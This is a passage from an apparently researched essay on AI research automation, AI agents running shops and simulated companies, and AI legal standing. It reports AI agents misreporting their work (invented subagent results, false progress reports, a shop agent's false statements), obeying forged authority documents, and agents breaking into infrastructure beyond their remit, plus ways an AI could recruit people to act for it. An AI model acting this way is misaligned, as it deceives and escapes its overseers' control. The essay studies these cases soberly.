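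Anthropic also examined how well its models choose what to do next. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is going wrong, but one who always followed it would give up many good decisions. As with the combinations of people and AI in controlled experiments, someone has to judge when to follow the AI's advice.

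### An outside test with open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on questions without a fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on.

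The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, which are both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the results came in, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

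The agents' weak point was judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, close to the authors' early ones, but dropped the most ambitious after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents also had a reviewer, another AI that saw only the finished draft. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. The system had a critic, as a lab does, but a rejection didn't force the agents to change course. Similarly, engineers at NASA raised the right objection, and the organisation had no good way to act on it.

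Checking worked better on smaller matters. The agents delegated tasks to subagents, and Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. This gives some support to the replication claim, because the system reproduced a simple institutional safeguard, but it didn't reproduce the harder part of running a lab, which is knowing when to abandon a whole project.

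Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They also didn't give an outside researcher the same question and six days to answer it, and many people would have failed too.

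### What happens to code review

Once AI writes most of the code, somebody still has to check it. The most detailed figures on this are in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a code base, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

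The company nearly reached the target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
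| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mainly by letting work skip human review. This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality, since engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. But that measure doesn't capture slower damage, such as code becoming harder to understand. Engineers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect on output is uncertain.

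He et al. found that changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging, with no increase in the number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. The two studies disagree about where the extra effort goes, but neither found that AI-written code saves reviewers effort.

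Anthropic also describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and now has Claude read every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website. The company credits that code to its engineers, so the test doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote. Those mistakes are harder to catch if the writer and the reviewer have the same blind spots.

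Agents may also change what colleagues know about each other. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of their main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours. An Anthropic employee said the small favours people used to ask of each other created "a little mutual awareness", which disappears when Claude does the favour. In the radio experiments, groups did better when members knew who was good at what. A lab could lose some of that knowledge without noticing until something breaks that the agents can't fix. No one has measured this, and an agent with access to everybody's logs might be a better guide to who knows what than the favours were.

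### How the slow steps limit the fast ones

The limit on faster chip design came from assuming that AI made one stage instantaneous. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, also covers stages that only get faster. If a fraction $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80 hours of the work tenfold, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. The share of the time spent on work that AI didn't speed up rises from 20% to 71%. Even if the accelerated work took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

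The law helps explain Anthropic's numbers. If AI made some of its research four times as fast but research as a whole less than twice as fast, the accelerated part took up less than two-thirds of the original time. This is only a rough check, because the numbers come from different months and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Still, it shows how staff can honestly report large gains when the company's overall pace hasn't doubled.

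The slow part of a project need not stay slow. In the 100-hour example, doubling the speed of the 20 slow hours would cut the project to 18 hours, 5.6 times as fast as the original. That is a bigger gain than eliminating the other 80 hours entirely, which would leave 20. A lab therefore has good reason to work on whatever is holding it up, as the software company did when it automated its reviews. Anthropic suggests that research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile problems and drop bad ones, may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. It adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes less taste than a breakthrough does.

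A lab could also manage with less research taste if it could test nearly every idea. Agents reduce the human time that experiments take, but each experiment still uses computing power. When computing power is scarce, somebody has to choose which experiments to run.

Some steps are slow on purpose. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. In August it tightened the rules again for work on Astra, its most capable model. The following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving work to other models. A lab that automated these decisions would go faster, but it would lose the delay that gives people time to find out what the agents have done.

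### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is how much algorithms improve with more research effort, $e$ is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and $c$ is how much AI's capabilities increase with better algorithms. If any of the three is small, each cycle of the loop adds less than the one before.

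Cunningham and his co-authors estimate $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate $c$ at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The loop then sustains itself only if $e$ is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

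To see how close the companies are, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

That is 9% per point, well short of 15%, and it is based on a survey answer that is probably too high. But it is an average over more than a year in which the agents improved a lot, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. They stress that their inputs are very uncertain, and they have almost no direct evidence on $e$.

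They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve quickly at tasks with a clear score and slowly at everything else. Claude's 52-fold speed-up and the two rejected papers fit that pattern. If such an AI improved only some of the algorithms that a model needs, the others would eventually limit progress, which would speed up for a while and then slow down.

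### What full automation would require

The same economists call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A lab could reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. To run without them, it would need AI that could do all of the following:

- choose problems that are worth months of computing power, and notice when a project has failed early enough to start another
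- check results as fast as it produces them, with reviewers that don't share the author's mistakes
- keep to its instructions and budget over a project that lasts months, which the agents in the NeurIPS test couldn't do for six days
- divide computing power between rival projects, and obtain more chips, electricity and data from outside the lab
- decide whether a new model is safe to release, and have other people accept that decision

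Better models might supply the first three, and the agents' progress on coding is a reason not to rule that out. A lab depends on other companies for chips and electricity, however good its models are. The last item depends partly on standing, which a lab can't give its AI by training it.

A lab doesn't have to meet all of these conditions to move much faster than it does today. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. If a few people set directions and agents did the rest, the lab would still be a human institution, and the dependence claim would still be true of it. But those people would have to judge far more work than they do now, with less time for each piece.

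## Trials in which AI agents run businesses

A shop is a much simpler institution than an AI lab, and its accounts soon show whether it is doing well. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has let several agents run small businesses with real customers, at first in collaboration with Anthropic. The reason such a business loses money matters more than the amount. A better model might fix poor judgement, and better records might prevent forgotten orders, but neither would help if landlords, suppliers or websites refused to deal with a machine. Only such refusals would be evidence of a lasting dependence on human institutions.

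### A small shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes, which were necessary because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't reach real suppliers.

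The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones, but it was a poor trader. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

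Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, different training or firmer instructions could make it a better shopkeeper.

On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. Shops have procedures to limit the damage when a human shopkeeper is forgetful or too generous, but none for a manager that wrongly claims to have a body. An AI system that copied a good shop's procedures would therefore still have lacked a safeguard it needed.

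### What checklists and an AI manager changed

Anthropic's December follow-up post, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business grew to two vending machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Some of the changes were new artifacts, such as a database of customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Claudius's inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, so the agent could look up the cost instead of having to remember it. The speed bugs in Hutchins's cockpit similarly spare pilots from having to remember speeds.

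Anthropic also made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the changes that helped most and concludes that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists pass on what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. People wrote this procedure, so the trial shows that an AI agent can benefit from one, but not that it would have come up with one itself.

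An added AI manager, Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each costing the shop the full price of an item. Cash rejected more than 100 requests from Claudius for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its manager. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, a weakness to expect when copies of a model check each other.

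Another agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothes and other merchandise, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Dividing the work seems to have helped this small organisation more than adding a supervisor did.

It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because the models and the tools improved at the same time and the employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would have separated the effect of the model from that of the tools.

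The agents were still easy to fool. An employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for Cash. Claudius then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The project's overseers had to reverse the decision. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they produced an official-looking document in which the board suspended Cash's authority. Cash accepted it, and everything in the shop became free. On a navy ship, rank settles who may give which orders. The shop had roles too, but its agents could not reliably check whether someone was entitled to give an order.

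Besides filling the fridges, people had to approve every purchase, because Claudius had no access to a payment system. When Claudius and Cash were about to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

### A shop with human employees

Andon Labs went further in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market in San Francisco. According to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, the company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told it to make a profit. Luna found painters and other contractors, advertised for staff and interviewed the candidates. It ended up with three employees, paid $22 to $24 an hour.

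Luna's staff handbook impressed the founders, but Luna's memory impressed them less. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept buying candles. Its mistakes in the work schedule forced the shop to close for three days. Within about two weeks of opening, the shop had lost $13,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely.

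The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done, monitored its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote the summary, so it is weaker evidence than the newspaper's report.

Luna may not be responsible for all of the losses, since a human manager might have lost money at Andon Market too. The shop is open 56 hours a week, according to the hours on its website. With one employee in the shop at $22 an hour, rent and wages come to about $12,800 a month. If the shop made $14 on each of its $28 mugs (an invented margin), it would have to sell more than 900 mugs a month, or about 30 a day, to cover those two costs. The founders also chose the location and decided not to use price tags, so that customers would have to ask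 Luna what things cost.

Luna managed the shop and hired its workers, but relied on a company run by people for legal standing. The founders' names are on the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay. The shop's website nevertheless describes it as "AI-owned" and calls Luna its owner.

### A simulated company that grants every permission

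A simulation can remove the question of standing. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a test by Princeton University researchers, an AI agent runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent writes computer programs to set prices, buy advertising, pay for research and negotiate with large clients. It can query 19 tables of business records, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations and complaints. Its decisions incur costs immediately, but the benefits may take weeks to arrive. Competitors also improve and customers' tastes change.

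At the start of each simulated week, the system clears the agent's history and leaves only its instructions and a file of its own notes. An agent that keeps poor notes therefore loses much of what it learned in earlier weeks.

The researchers ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results in the version of July 2026:

| Entrant | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
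| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 3 | $38,000 |
| Fixed rules without AI | not given | $15.8 million |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The researchers estimated that the most anyone could earn was roughly $2.2 billion.

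No model did as well as the fixed rules, which kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent demand. The comparison favours the rules, because people who knew the simulation wrote them, tried many settings and reported the best, whereas each agent had to learn about the market while running the company. The results include no human manager, so they don't show whether a person new to the company would have done better than the agents.

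Most of the failures came from poor judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to trouble by spending less and waiting, which let it finish its best run, but with only $71,000. Fable 5 kept changing its plans as conditions changed. It spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. The long horizon was not the only difficulty, because none of the models tested over just 50 days made a profit.

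Cash is also a narrow measure of a company's health. Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both count as successes because they kept the money they had made earlier. Fable 5 still had a small customer base in the final week, so its best run is better evidence that an agent could keep a business going.

An earlier version of the test gave much higher figures. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that Fable 5 scored $47.15 million and that two other models also beat the fixed rules. One of Fable 5's runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and in the other two, Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests. The fixed rules scored $15.76 million in both versions, so the simulated market probably didn't get harder. A change in the software around the agents seems a more likely reason for the lower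 scores in the later version. In *CEO-Bench*, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in their makers' own coding tools, where they took fewer actions per simulated day.

### Why the businesses failed

| Failure | Where it happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Selling items for less than they cost | Project Vend, first phase | Missing records |
| Promising unrealistic prices and delivery times | Project Vend, first phase | Missing procedure |
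| Bringing back discounts after abolishing them | Project Vend, first phase | Memory and judgement |
| Obeying a forged board decision | Project Vend, Wall Street Journal | Missing procedure and poor judgement |
| Closing because of a faulty work schedule | Andon Market | Memory and judgement |
| Cutting costs and waiting as the money ran down | CEO-Bench | Judgement |

These causes overlap, because a shopkeeper with better judgement needs fewer checklists. None of these failures happened because outsiders refused to deal with a machine.

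One business that did meet such a refusal was HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded in 2025 and staffed with AI agents. LinkedIn banned accounts belonging to the agents. They also reported progress on work that nobody had done. A manager could have caught the false reports by asking to see the work, but no checklist or better model would have entitled the agents to a LinkedIn account. Still, LinkedIn could change its rules, so the ban supports the dependence claim only as long as enough companies keep such rules.

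People had arranged the other trials to avoid refusals, so the lack of refusals in them is little evidence of how outsiders would treat an AI business. Andon Labs stood in for the wholesaler in the first shop, and a person approved purchases in the second phase. At Andon Market, the founders signed the lease and their company employed the staff. CEO-Bench leaves out legal compliance and fundraising, where a regulator or an investor would probably ask who is responsible. These trials therefore test whether an agent can do a manager's work when people take formal responsibility for the business. They don't test whether the agent could make binding contracts in its own name, which is a legal question.

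The results count against a simple version of the replication claim, in which a capable model with a bank account and some tools would run a business about as well as a firm does. In Project Vend, the agents came closer to that level when people added the kinds of records and routines that firms already use.

### What a single shop can show

If an AI agent ran a shop at a steady profit for a year without help, that would show that an agent can run one. Losing money shows much less, because another attempt might turn out differently. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol started all three runs with the same settings and the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events. One run made more than $10 million and the other two went bankrupt around day 190, so a single run could have given a misleading impression of the model's ability. Andon Market is a single run, with no similar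 human-managed shop for comparison.

Customers also behaved unusually in these trials. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius for fun, which probably made the shop look worse than it would have in an ordinary office. Andon Market got newspaper coverage that a new boutique wouldn't normally get, which may have helped its sales.

The shop trials all used models that are now out of date. Project Vend began with Sonnet 3.7 and ended with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6, which opened Andon Market, finished its best run in CEO-Bench with $38,000, while Fable 5 finished with more than 300 times as much. That ratio doesn't carry over to running a shop, but it is a reason not to treat Luna's early losses as a limit on what later models could do. The CEO-Bench results date from July 2026 and don't cover models released since.

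The need for human help may outlast these models, but the trials don't measure it well. Anthropic says its agents still needed a great deal of support in the second phase, both to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers, but it doesn't say how many hours this took. If an employee earning $50 an hour spent ten hours a week helping a shop that made $300 a week, the business would lose $200 a week once the employee's time was counted. Recording how long each intervention took and why it was needed would also show which kinds of help become unnecessary with a better model.

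## Legal standing, legitimacy and access

In the business trials, people signed the lease, employed the staff and approved the payments. An agent that could do all of a shopkeeper's other work would still have needed people to do this, because a signature is binding only if the landlord and the courts treat it as binding.

### Why a correct verdict doesn't make a judge

The philosopher John Searle explains facts like this in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Printed paper is money only because people accept it as money, whereas a mountain's height doesn't depend on what people think. Searle calls facts that depend on acceptance institutional facts. They follow rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a lawyer whom the state has appointed (X) counts as a judge (Y) in that state's courts (C). Being a judge gives the lawyer powers that legal skill alone would not.

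An AI system could predict every verdict of a court and still not be a judge, because no prison would have to hold someone it found guilty. A court's authority, like a tax office's, has to come from other people, which limits the claim that AI can replicate institutions.

The limit doesn't depend on what machines are like, though. People accept general rules without having to approve each case. Searle notes that a banknote slipping through a crack in the printing works is still money, even if nobody ever sees it. A legislature could likewise make a program's output count as a verdict. Two companies can already agree to pay whatever a program calculates, although a court would enforce their contract, not the program's decision. AI agents could also use tokens as money among themselves, but no human supplier would have to accept them.

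Some social facts don't need this kind of acceptance. The philosopher Amie Thomasson gives the example of a recession, which can exist before anyone believes in it. An AI system that sold enough shares could help cause one even if nobody recognised its right to trade.

### Who answers for an AI system's actions

Only legal persons, which are human beings and organisations such as companies, can own property, make contracts and sue. No major legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, and Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have passed statutes against recognising them.

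Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person looks at the terms. The contract binds the parties and not the programs. The Act's term for such a program is "electronic agent", but the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006) treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program has no assets, so it could not pay the damages that a human agent may owe for exceeding their authority.

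When programs trade with each other, courts have to decide whose knowledge counts. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, a trading firm that had gained from them, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020, after considering what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software. This test works for a program with fixed rules but would be harder to apply to an AI agent whose offers nobody could have foreseen.

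*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, deals with an AI system's mistakes. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline didn't allow claims after travel, and it refused him a refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

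The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a California statute in force since January 2026 has a similar effect. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Rules like these make a business answerable for its AI, which also gives customers some reason to deal with it.

### Inventors and authors

The leading American case on AI inventors is the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied for two patents and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* explains that the court ruled against him because the Patent Act describes inventors as "individuals", and the judges found no sign that Congress meant anything but human beings. They didn't have to decide whether DABUS had invented anything,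 and Congress could change the outcome by amending the Act.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled against Thaler in 2025, holding that copyright law also requires a human author, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in March 2026. People who use AI can still patent inventions they conceived themselves. If no person conceived an invention, nobody can patent it, but anyone can make and sell it. DABUS's lack of standing therefore prevents a monopoly on the invention but doesn't make it less useful.

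After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author in early 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ruled that journals should not list AI as an author because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity. The Committee on Publication Ethics adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

These rules assume that the people who answer for a paper also did the intellectual work. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from its Astra model, but declined to claim human authorship because it thought that would misrepresent how the proofs came about. The medical editors' rules also require an author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. By that standard, a proof generated entirely by AI might have no eligible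 author, because the model can't answer for it and the people who can didn't think of it.

### A company with no human members

The simplest way around these rules is for a human principal to use their own legal standing on the AI system's behalf, as Andon Labs' founders did when they signed the lease. The system then depends on someone who can withdraw at any time.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to remove that person. It uses the limited liability company, an American form of business whose members can write many of its rules themselves:

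1. Someone sets up a company and becomes its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever an AI system decides.
3. The founder leaves, and the company carries on without members.

The company, controlled by the AI system, could own property, make contracts and sue. However, the model statute that many states follow dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this. In 2018, the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected his reading of the law and doubted that courts would accept it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks such companies are possible but dangerous, because they could finance crimes and leave nobody to imprison.

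Even if the courts allowed it, the company would need a bank account, and American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening one. The company also exists only because a state registers it, and that state can change the rules for its continued existence.

### The case for giving AI systems some rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law so that sufficiently capable AI systems with goals of their own can make contracts, own property and sue. They argue for these rights on grounds of human safety, and their argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

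They see a danger that people and such systems would each do best by striking first. In an example with invented figures, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

If enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, and trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each, then attacking a peaceful partner yields 4 instead of 5. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on many small deals, in which neither side risks much at once and both have a reason to keep trading.

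Their argument is weaker if people eventually have little to sell, because the value of peace would then fall back toward 3. An AI system could also spend its property on preparing an attack, and courts would need some way to enforce judgments against a system with thousands of copies. The proposal also conflicts with the strict claim that AI systems can do nothing effective without standing. If that were true, people would have no need to offer them rights in exchange for peace.

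### Winning help without standing

An AI system may not need rights if it can persuade people to act for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person.

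The AI models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from volume, as the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

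In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

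The AI got this help without any standing of its own, but it benefited from the standing of the researchers, who had recruited and paid the participants, and of the well-known charity that received the money. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that many platforms require users to prove who they are, so a persuasive system may not reach the people it is meant to influence.

Small effects can still matter when an AI system needs only one person. Suppose it asks 500 people to open a bank account on its behalf, and each independently has a 1% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is

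$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

Requiring an AI system to act through a human principal is a weak barrier unless someone checks what the principal is doing, because a system that can contact many people needs to find only one who is willing. Winning over a court or a scientific field is harder because one willing person isn't enough.

AI agents have also had effects without anyone's permission. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) recalls that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Access gained this way can be lost. An owner can shut intruders out, a bank can sometimes reverse a transfer, and LinkedIn could ban a start-up's AI agents. But nobody can undo the copying of secret data, so some effects last even without acceptance.

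### How institutions slow the spread of AI

Other effects last only if people adopt a result and keep using it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of AI's economic effects are like this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Factories took decades to gain the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use.

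This argument is about speed, so it supports a long but not permanent period of dependence. It applies best where a body such as a hospital or a regulator has the power to refuse. Where an organisation can adopt its own product, the delay may be short, as it was when Claude took over writing most of Anthropic's code. Narayanan and Kapoor's account also leaves out much of what an AI system could do by bypassing institutions.

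### Who found Anthropic's enzymes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system, called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what ART does.

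Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had used Claude for three years and shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Mestre's work contributed to the discovery.

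Both sides could be right, since two groups can find the same thing independently. Anthropic's statement that it knew of no published work on ART is also consistent with Mestre's account. An outside investigator could compare his dated conversations with the model's training data and the agents' full instructions. Until someone does, the case is poor evidence about whether Claude can make discoveries without a human laboratory's help.

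The dispute affects who gets the credit under science's priority rule, but not what the enzymes do. If researchers come to believe that they could lose priority by showing unpublished work to an AI, they may stop showing it. AI companies would then lose some cooperation even if the suspicion was false.

### What a machine-checked proof still requires

Mathematics offers a better test of whether a result can succeed on its own, because a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which came from roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check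 every step.

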